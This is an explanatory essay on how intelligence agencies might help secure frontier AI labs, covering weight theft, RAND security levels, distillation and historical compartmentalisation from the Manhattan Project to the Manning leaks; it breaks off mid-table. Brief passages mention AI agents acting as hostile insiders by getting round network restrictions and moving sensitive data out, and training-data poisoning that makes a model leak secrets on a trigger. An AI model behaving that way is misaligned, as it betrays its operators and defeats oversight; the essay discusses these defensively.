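# Intelligence agencies and the security and oversight of frontier AI: what they can do and where they have failed

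## What AI labs need to protect, and what the agencies have been asked to do

Intelligence agencies collect other states' secrets and protect their own state's secrets from foreign spies. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump also ordered US agencies to help private companies protect the most advanced artificial intelligence. These companies, known as frontier AI labs, are the few that train the most capable models, and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. On 8 December the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it was working with AI companies against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026).

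The agencies have spent decades vetting staff, dividing secrets among people, watching for insiders who copy files, defending networks and running large technical projects in secret. They have also failed at most of these tasks, sometimes badly. Both their experience and their failures are relevant to what an AI company should accept from them and which of their habits it should copy.

### The agencies and their civilian neighbours

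The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US government's intelligence agencies, known together as the intelligence community. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the White House task force on AI. Trump calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new*, 2026).

The NSA mainly gathers intelligence from communications and electronic signals, known as signals intelligence. Its director is also responsible for the security of classified and military networks and commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. NSA staff therefore know from their own work how a state breaks into a well-guarded network, which few people at an AI company do. The agency's AI Security Center, the unit that deals with the labs, is part of a larger office that helps defence contractors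 and other firms with their cyber defences. In an October 2026 press release, the NSA used the name Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently for the same unit (NSA, 2026).

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, mainly from human sources. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, lists the CIA among the agencies likely to matter for AI security, though Trump's June directives gave it no specific job. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is responsible for counterintelligence (finding and stopping other states' spying) inside the United States, and can also investigate and make arrests.

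Two civilian bodies work on related problems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs cyber defence for most of the civilian government and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the labs. Neither body spies, and both do much of their work in public, which makes them easier partners for a company with foreign staff and customers. It also means they have less first-hand knowledge of what foreign intelligence services are planning.

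By June 2026, CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign of CISA in the new task force.

In Britain, by contrast, the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The centre publishes advice, helps companies through serious attacks and is the public face of British cyber defence. A British firm that wants the government's help against hackers therefore normally goes to a branch of an intelligence agency.

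### Files and know-how

A lab's most valuable single possession is its model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the standard study of how to guard them, was published by RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation. It argues for concentrating on weights because a leading model costs far more to make than a stolen one costs to run. Making one takes vast computing power, data and expertise. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models have long since overtaken both. Running a stolen model takes computing power, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture (its structure before training), which a thief might be able to work out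 from the weights.

A thief who has the weights can also strip out the safety training that the lab added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Nobody can recall the stolen copy. RAND's researchers counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. Their examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

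Still, weights have properties that favour the defender. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and produces detectable traffic. Hardly any of the staff and customers who use a model need to read the weights themselves, so a lab can put the files behind an interface that passes questions in and answers out.

Algorithmic insights have neither property. They are the methods and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train, and they are found in code, documents and people's heads. Thiergart noted that such a secret can amount to a couple of lines of code. RAND's researchers similarly noted that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in memory, and that many more people need to know it, from those looking for improvements to those making the model run efficiently. They reasonably left the protection of such knowledge outside their study, but as a result the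 scale most people use to describe a lab's security covers only the easier half of the problem.

A criminal case of October 2026 illustrates the harder half of the problem. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had put it there about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in that room, which often covered unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with the government. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference room*, reported that OpenAI saw no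 indication that the engineer had taken weights or source code, and that the complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. The charge is an allegation, and the case may have nothing to do with a foreign state. But if the complaint is right about the method, even perfect security for the weights would not have stopped it.

In distillation, an attacker sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers, which requires no break-in. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The second model approximates the original's abilities, but the attacker does not obtain the original's weights. Because the attacker uses the model as a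 customer, defending against distillation means spotting odd patterns of use, which takes different skills from securing the servers that hold the weights.

Thiergart added two worries that have little to do with theft. The first is that a rival could sabotage the training data or the model itself, perhaps so subtly that the lab wastes months before anyone notices. She argued that this danger grows as competitors catch up, so a lab would need strong security even against a country with nothing left to steal from it. The second is that the model could act as an insider and misuse its legitimate access. By October 2026, the NSA, CISA and others had issued ten practices for handling incidents of this kind, in which AI agents act outside their users' intent, for instance by getting round network restrictions or moving sensitive data out.

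### How secure the labs are

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and defined a security level for each (SL1 to SL5). A lab at a given level can probably stop attackers of the corresponding class and any weaker class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who that might be |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist with free tools |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A skilled hacker who tries many companies and moves on |
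| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A well-funded criminal gang, or an employee with a grudge |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A foreign intelligence service doing its ordinary work |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | The few targets a major power wants most |

The classes are points on a continuum, with large steps between them. SL2 consists of measures typical of a well-run company, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires staff to give a second proof of identity besides a password. At SL3, the lab must let people and programs use the weights only through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. SL5 calls for completely disconnecting the systems that hold the weights from outside networks. This conflicts with selling access to commercial models, because customers reach them over the internet. Thiergart listed as an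 open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep serving a model at all.

The SL scale is based on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including six government information-security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. It asked them how feasible each method of attack would be for each class of attacker, then took a rough average of their answers. Most of the experts scored only a minority of the methods. For some techniques known only to states, there was no public evidence of real cases, so the researchers relied on the word of several experts that such cases existed. This is probably the best anyone could do in the open, but an SL rating has much less authority than the result of a physical test.

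Estimates of where the labs stand on the scale come from people with partial access. In May 2025 Thiergart said that most were at the end of SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps adopting some SL4 measures, and that others were far lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that no lab had published its level. She had reason to know, but also a cause to promote, because she was then co-leading a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that aims to make SL5 possible for American labs.

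A newer estimate comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were highly vulnerable to state hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, describes its evidence as security reviews and two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below level 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same placing, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below level 3. Anonymous sources and unpublished reviews are limited evidence, but they agree with Thiergart's estimate from a year and a half earlier. This is worrying because the models had become far more capable and more worth stealing in the meantime, while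 the labs' position on the scale had hardly moved.

### What section 4(c) orders

The agencies' mandate to help AI labs comes from a single paragraph, section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, Trump told four officials to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, working through the AI Security Center. The paragraph lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include".

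*Sharing threat intelligence.* An agency can warn a lab which foreign group is targeting it, and which servers and tools the group is using. The agency may know this from reading the attackers' communications, whereas the lab sees only what reaches its own network. But a detailed warning can reveal how the agency got the information, so the agency then has to remove some of the detail or find someone at the lab with a security clearance, the government's permission to receive classified information.

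*Joint AI red-team exercises.* A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The phrase could mean attacking the company's network or trying to make the model itself misbehave, which require different people. Thiergart had asked for the first kind, with intelligence agencies testing the labs' progress towards SL4 and SL5. The second kind overlaps with the voluntary programme for testing models before release, which a separate executive order set up. The NSA has a key role in that programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

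*Help with vetting staff.* An employer can check references and criminal records, but it cannot search intelligence files to learn that an applicant's old colleague works for a foreign intelligence service. The memorandum offers help with vetting but stops short of clearances for everyone, perhaps deliberately. Thiergart considered the US clearance process too slow for the industry and noted that a very large share of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens.

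*Joint research* covers security research that companies "cannot undertake alone". Some of the problems Thiergart lists as unsolved might qualify, such as building a training system with far fewer parts to attack, or containing and monitoring an AI that behaves like a hostile insider.

*Protecting data centres.* The weights are stored in data centres, so the offer covers guards and fences as well as network security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that data centres have recently become more attractive targets in periods of international tension.

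*Technical support like that given to defence contractors.* This last item may be the most practical on the list, because the NSA already provides free cybersecurity services to companies that supply the military and would not have to invent new ones for AI labs.

Section 4(c) leaves out some likely partners. It assigns no duty to the FBI, which would investigate a spy inside a lab, though the FBI's director received the memorandum. It also doesn't mention CISA or CAISI, and the memorandum was not addressed to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. Trump attached no money to the memorandum, which is subject to whatever Congress appropriates.

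The help is for "willing" companies, so none has to accept it. But elsewhere in the memorandum Trump told the agencies to adopt the newest models faster and, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policies. One of those policies is that companies must not be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, so a lab that opens its security arrangements to the agency is also dealing with part of a large and demanding customer.

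The officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. Whether they met the deadline is not publicly known. The NSA's statement of 8 December confirms that some collaboration exists, but as reported by Reuters it gives no start date, does not list the companies and does not mention the memorandum. The agency was also responding to reports that it wanted to restrict cryptography research, so it had a motive to stress how helpful it was being. Compliance is hard to judge because Section 4(c) sets no number of partnerships and requires no report, so a few meetings with one lab might be enough. The memorandum does require the officials to submit documents on its security strategy and testing methods to the White House for review.

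A second 120-day period began on 15 October, when the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter, and ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's task as settling how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

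### The case for bringing the agencies in

The argument for involving the agencies is that a company cannot hold off a determined state by itself. A major power has the money and patience to keep a large team on one target for years. A lab also has no legal power to intercept a foreign service's messages, break into its servers to see what it has taken, or arrest its agents. According to Thiergart, SL5, the top of the scale, is the only level that requires industry and government to build the defences together. On the *Financial Times*' evidence, the leading labs are not yet reliably at SL3, so they could do a good deal first without any spy agency's help.

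The labs seem to accept at least some of the argument. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) describes them recruiting from the intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. Hiring gives the labs expertise without giving the government access, but it does not give them the agencies' legal powers or fresh intelligence about who is attacking.

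Thiergart wants the government involved but doubted that its usual methods would fit. She was concerned about slow clearances, and she expected the extreme division of information common in secret US programmes to reduce the labs' productivity too much. She also thought their engineers were unlikely to move to a guarded site in the desert. She advised reusing what the government does well, adapting it where possible and inventing the rest.

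Following that advice requires knowing what the government does well. The agencies have powers and information that no company has, but that doesn't mean they keep secrets well. In 2013 one contractor, Edward Snowden, took a huge store of the NSA's own documents. The case for involving the agencies therefore depends on their record, which could easily support one method and not another.

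## Dividing knowledge: the record from the atomic bomb to the wars after 2001

Secret government programmes divide work so that each person learns only what their task requires, which limits what one traitor or careless talker can give away. Officials call this compartmentalisation. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, became the model for it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), the project pioneered or refined compartmentalisation, along with hidden budgets and cover stories for secret sites. It is also unusually well documented, because the government has declassified the project's own 36-volume history.

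### How a compartment works

Someone in charge first has to decide what each compartment contains. Ideally, people in one compartment can do their work without knowing the secrets in another. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, had his officers divide up knowledge of even single objects. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, they split up the blueprints of the production plants so that each sheet revealed as little as possible about the whole. They also told commercial firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and had plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers.

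The next step is to list who may enter. Under the project's two rules, people could have information only if they needed it to do their job, and only as much as the job required. A security clearance or a high rank was not enough. Staff worked in small teams, each on its own part of the job, and could not inspect or discuss another team's work.

Controlling what passes between compartments is harder, because the parts eventually have to fit together. In June 1943 Groves met the heads of the Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors, and of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both. The agreement listed what could and could not be shared, and the forbidden categories included production reactors, weapons and the timetable. It also named the people who could take part and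 limited them to formal reports, secret letters or visits. The most sensitive information could be shared only when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, or a specially chosen group leader travelled to Chicago. Anything outside the agreement needed special permission from Groves or the officer who ran the project day to day.

Finally, someone has to investigate breaches. The project had its own counterintelligence staff, with eleven branch offices across the country. They tried to trace every leak to its source because, although most came from carelessness or ignorance, any of them might have been a sign of a spy ring. In 1943, for example, they found several Protestant clergymen in the South preaching about the terrible energy in uranium-235, the form of uranium used in one type of bomb. They traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

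### Half a million people

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to find that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Construction sites lost and replaced nearly a fifth of their workers every month, so Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. At most a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos.

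Without compartments, that turnover would have badly damaged security. Hundreds of thousands of people quit or lost their jobs during the project, and nobody could have watched them all afterwards. But most had little to reveal, because they did not know what their own plant was making. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. According to the Nuclear Museum, each worker also signed a pledge of silence, and a large propaganda campaign warned against "loose talk".

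The declassified history records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards. Officials took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secret material, usually a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. They also investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. The leak investigations amount to roughly one for every 320 people, which is not many for a workforce of this size, but they cover only the leaks that investigators noticed, and a competent spy would try to avoid detection.

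The system worked against its intended targets. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* concludes that no German or Japanese spy penetrated the project. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that a bomb programme existed, but learned nothing more.

Groves also applied his rule to members of Congress, which was possible while the money came out of existing Army funds. By early 1944 officials expected the project to need at least $600 million for the following fiscal year, so they briefed the leaders of both parties in the House, and later those in the Senate. Most other members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In 1943 officials talked Albert Engel, a congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, out of a visit. He heard rumours of waste and insisted in February 1945 on seeing the sites. That May he and four colleagues spent two days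 at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. They could no longer have changed much, because the bomb was two months from its first test and most of the $2 billion had been spent, but they came away satisfied.

### The Soviet sources

Soviet intelligence did far better than German intelligence, mainly because it could draw on ideological sympathy. Thousands of Americans, including a number of physicists, belonged to the Communist Party. Most of those who passed on atomic secrets volunteered, and few did it for money.

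Counterintelligence agents caught some of the spies. In 1943 they discovered that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco through local Communists. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and when possible the Army drafted them into harmless posts where it could watch them. In April 1944 the FBI learned of a Soviet agent with contacts in the Chicago laboratory, but he had already sent considerable technical information to the consulate in New York.

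These successes made officials overconfident. According to the project's internal history, written in 1944, quick action had prevented spies from getting any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found this assessment on a page that the government had overlooked when it declassified the rest. The assessment was wrong. At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to Moscow, and none of them knew about the other two.

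Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1941 while in Britain, and later came to America with a team of British scientists. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, made contact with the Soviets in November 1944 and gave them material on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. His information was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped confirm it. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who also worked on implosion, had his wife pass what he learned to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

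A fourth source, George Koval, was at Oak Ridge. He was an American trained by Soviet military intelligence, and the US Army made him a radiation-safety technician. The job took him around much of the site because radiation had to be measured in every building. He later worked at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the bomb's trigger. The public learned about him only in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous award.

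Others have never been identified. In the summer of 1944 a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret documents about the project and disappeared. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

Compartments did little against Fuchs because they limit a spy to what his job requires him to know, and Fuchs's job required him to know most of the design. He worked in the Theoretical Division, which calculated how the parts of the bomb would behave together. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by MI5, the British security service, he developed many of the designs, equations and techniques himself. Before Los Alamos he had worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, one of the main methods of enriching uranium, so he knew about the fuel as well as the weapon.

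Los Alamos was also more open internally than the rest of the project. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how Oppenheimer insisted, with some success, that the laboratory's scientists remain an academic community, and he held regular colloquia where they discussed each other's problems. Groves tolerated this because he wanted the bomb quickly. Stricter limits on sharing information inside the laboratory might have reduced what Hall and Greenglass could pass on. They would have restricted Fuchs less, unless Groves had been willing to do without people who understood the whole weapon.

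The more visible precautions at Los Alamos caught none of these spies either, according to Restricted Data, Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, which calls them "security theater". In *Los Alamos From Below*, an account of his time there, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls a censor removing a shopping list from one of his wife's letters because it was mistaken for code.

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs in 1949 by reading old Soviet cables, in a programme called Venona. His confession in January 1950 led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold. Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, because Soviet intelligence had broken its own compartments by sending one courier to both men. Hall refused to admit anything, and since the government would not reveal Venona in open court, it never charged him.

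### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design nearly identical to the American one of 1945. The Department of Energy's historians think espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. *Catching Fuchs*, in History Today, estimates that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets six months to two years, and experts cited by the Nuclear Museum say one to two years.

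Georgii Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, said in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most". He had a reason to play down their help, because he and his colleagues wanted credit for their work. Former Soviet intelligence officers had the opposite motive and claimed in the 1990s that their information was behind the success. The scientists responded by publishing the secret record. They accepted that the intelligence had kept them off false trails, but it had left many questions for them to answer, and Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. All these figures are guesses about what would have happened without the spies, but Flerov's is close to the American one, which is some reassurance.

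In 1942 Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had largely stopped appearing in Britain and America. He took this as one sign of secret work on a bomb and wrote to warn Stalin. Soviet intelligence already knew of the work, probably from John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British official with access to discussions of the bomb. But anyone who followed the journals could have reached Flerov's conclusion without the help of spies.

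### What the walls cost

Project scientists complained about compartmentalisation more than about any other security measure. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first pressed for a bomb programme, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the realisation that enough uranium-235 could be produced. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. If he was right, the policy delayed the United States by about as much time as spying saved the Soviet Union. Nobody can check the figure, and Szilard was among the system's fiercest critics, so his testimony is better evidence that there was a delay than of its length.

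Groves thought that the rules saved time by making scientists "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. That may well be true of a plant operator following a fixed procedure, but it is less convincing for research, where useful ideas often come from somebody working on a different problem. Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman's group sent him to Chicago to learn about each team's work. By his account, when one physicist explained a difficulty to him, he suggested another approach, and within half an hour the man had solved a problem that had occupied the team for three months. Feynman may have embellished the story, but it is plausible that an outsider's suggestion could help in this way, and Groves's rules were designed to make such conversations rare.

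In September 1945, the physicist James Franck granted that the Army had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

Secrecy could have killed people at Oak Ridge. Enough uranium-235 in one place will start a chain reaction, which can release a burst of radiation that kills people nearby even if the uranium doesn't explode like a bomb. Water makes this more likely because it slows the neutrons that split the atoms, and slow neutrons split them more readily. A quantity that is safe as dry metal can therefore be dangerous in solution. The physicists at Los Alamos understood this, but the people who stored and moved the uranium at Oak Ridge did not, because the Army had kept its purpose from them.

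The physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant and raised the alarm. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* recounts that when Feynman followed, he found the situation even worse than Segrè had reported. Workers were wheeling glass containers of green uranium solution around the plant. Segrè had noticed large stacks of boxes in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the distance between the stacks mattered as much as their size.

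The Army did not want Feynman to explain the danger to the staff. On Oppenheimer's advice, he replied that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's workers knew. The Army relented, and he taught the workers what to avoid. This account comes from Feynman himself, though the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. From late 1945, Oak Ridge had its own research group studying safe quantities of uranium in the gaseous diffusion plant, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*.

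Even a careful officer can misapply the need-to-know rule, because applying it means predicting what each person will need to know. The Army judged that workers could handle uranium without knowing what it was for, and the workers could not ask about a danger they had never heard of. It took someone with information from both sides of the secrecy barrier to notice the mistake.

### Bletchley Park

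Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, Bletchley Park, kept its secret for even longer. It employed around 9,000 people at its peak, divided into sections that knew little about one another's work. People in one hut broke German messages, and people in another translated them and wrote the reports. Commanders who received these reports had to hide the source from the Germans, for instance by sending a reconnaissance aircraft to "find" a convoy before attacking it.

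The Germans went on using their Enigma cipher machines until the end of the war. The British public learned the story only in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. Thousands of people had kept the secret for almost thirty years, many even from their husbands and wives.

Moscow had known since the war. Cairncross moved to Bletchley in 1942 and smuggled out decrypted German messages, including material on German plans before the battle of Kursk in 1943. Like Fuchs, he did not need access to other compartments. He worked on the translated messages, which combined the results of all the secret work, and he could take them without understanding how the codebreakers had got them.

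Bletchley and the Manhattan Project both kept their secrets from the wartime enemy and the newspapers, but sympathisers inside each passed them to the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

### A formula for leaks

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how likely a secret is to come out if many people share it. The physicist David Robert Grimes built the model to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings, but it applies to any secret that a single leak would expose.

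Suppose that N people know the secret and that each has the same small chance p of giving it away in any year. The chance that a given person keeps quiet for the year is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of failure, so that the chance of the secret coming out within t years is

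L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The formula holds when the number of people stays the same. The original paper also applied it to groups that shrink as members die, and got curves where the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the changing rate year by year, without changing the result for a constant group.

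Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the NSA's internet surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's misuse of forensic evidence. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out, and calculated p from that. PRISM gave the lowest figure, about 0.000004 per person per year, and the FBI case the highest, about 0.000245. The two figures give very different predictions over five years.

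| People who know | Chance of exposure if p = 0.000004 | Chance of exposure if p = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 30,000 | 43% | 99% |

The first column of results gives the best numerical argument for compartments. At the lower leak rate, cutting the number of people who know the secret from 30,000 to 1,000 reduces the chance of exposure from nearly even to remote. But the second column shows that the chance of exposure depends heavily on which scandal is used to estimate the leak rate, p.

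There are good reasons to distrust any precise figure here. For PRISM, Grimes deliberately gave conspirators the benefit of the doubt by counting all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing the secret, although far fewer did. This makes p too low. But he looked only at secrets that came out, which pushes p up. *Do conspiracies tend to fail?*, a philosophical critique, calls the study seriously flawed and points out that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. Grimes's model also gives everyone the same chance of leaking, although a convinced Communist at Los Alamos was plainly a greater risk than an average colleague.

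The model has a bigger problem when the aim is to protect secrets from a foreign state. It counts only public exposure, which spies try to avoid because stolen information is often worth more if the victim doesn't know it has gone. A lack of news reports is therefore poor evidence that a secret is safe. If Los Alamos is treated as 2,000 people over two and a half years, the formula with the lower p gives a 2% chance of exposure, and the public did learn nothing before August 1945. Yet at least three people there were passing secrets to Moscow. That is roughly 0.0006 known spies per person per year, about 150 times the lower p. Even if twice as many people worked there, the rate of spying was far higher than the model's rate of leaks. However, one laboratory in one war is a tiny sample, and few employers today have as many committed sympathisers of a foreign power on their staff.

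### Sharing after September 2001

For decades after the atomic bomb, American agencies treated need-to-know as the normal way to handle secrets. The attacks of 11 September 2001 turned official opinion against it. In 2004 the official 9/11 Commission found that agencies had held useful information without getting it to people who could have acted on it. For example, the NSA had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000. The NSA had not distributed it, and no other agency requested it, although they could have obtained it that way.

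The commission objected that need-to-know assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, a problem already seen at Oak Ridge. It also found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but nothing for sharing too little. The commissioners wanted a culture of "need-to-share" instead.

They wanted agencies to separate the content of a report from the details of how the agencies had obtained it, so that more people could read the content. A shared network would let people search across agencies but restrict access to particular data, and an audit trail would record who had looked at what.

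The government did more to share information than to control its use. In 2005 the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department agreed to pay for a database of State Department cables, the reports that diplomats send home. It opened in 2006 and was connected to SIPRNet, a military network for information classified up to secret. Nearly half a million government employees and contractors could soon use it, according to a Washington Post account excerpted by beSpacific. Investigators later found that the database had no features to detect unauthorised downloading, according to Federal News Network's *State database flaws possibly linked to WikiLeaks* (2011). The State Department made it difficult to copy files to discs or flash drives on its own computers. But a senior official admitted that it could not oversee how other agencies handled its data, the Deccan Herald reported.

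In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst stationed in Iraq, copied the cables from a SIPRNet computer and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the charge sheet mentioned more than 150,000 cables, while Manning claimed in an online chat to have copied 250,000 onto CDs. The National Security Archive puts the total, including military reports, at 750,000 documents. A court sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Barack Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

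Manning had permission to use the network, and no one had decided that an analyst in Iraq needed a quarter of a million diplomatic cables from around the world. With half a million people and the lower leak rate, Grimes's formula gives a 97% chance of exposure within four years. That figure is no more reliable than the others, but a group that large was almost certain to contain someone willing to leak. The system needed to limit how much one person could take, or at least alert somebody when a user began copying thousands of cables. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that witnesses at a Senate hearing also blamed failures in SIPRNet's security.

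Some intelligence officers still thought the wider access had been right. Michael Tanji, formerly of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told The World (2013) that it had mostly been a good thing because better information leads to better decisions, though he accepted that it also made misuse more likely. The State Department's first response was cruder than the commission's design. Scientific American reported that the department cut the link between its database and the military network. This protected the cables from another leak like Manning's, but it also removed access for everyone who had been using them properly.

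## What dividing knowledge would mean inside an AI lab

RAND's 2024 security scale covers a lab's model weights but not its algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds a second RAND scale for those insights. It sets five levels of security against the same five classes of attacker as the first, and relies on compartmentalisation more than on any other defence.

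The new scale describes what a lab would probably need to protect a given idea from a given attacker. It doesn't cover which ideas are worth protecting, and a lab could sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

### Where the levels come from

RAND's researchers consulted 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025 and the other ten contributed in their own time. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could carry out each method of attack, and whether defences could stop it. The researchers turned the answers into scores out of five, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

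The panel knew much more about security than about AI research. It included four security engineers, four security managers and three specialists in spying through human sources, but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. Its views on what a spy can do therefore deserve more weight than its views on how much restriction a research team can work under.

The researchers listed 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories that run from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. They took 38 from the study of model weights and added six. Five of the six are possible because people can speak an idea aloud, remember it or display it on a screen. A spy can draw an engineer into a seemingly innocent conversation, approach former employees, watch or listen from outside the building, plant a device inside it, or look over someone's shoulder. The sixth is to poison a model's training data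 so that the model leaks secrets when it is given a certain trigger.

The experts rated human spying and staff carelessness as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. Training an agent and getting him hired takes a capable organisation, but almost anyone can chat to a researcher at a conference or find a password that an engineer left in public code.

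### Climbing the ladder

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an invented lab. One team has found a training recipe that achieves the same performance with much less computing power. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of training data.

| Level | How the lab divides knowledge | What Dr Chen receives | What stops a thief in her account from going further |
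|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary logins only | The full recipe | Nothing |
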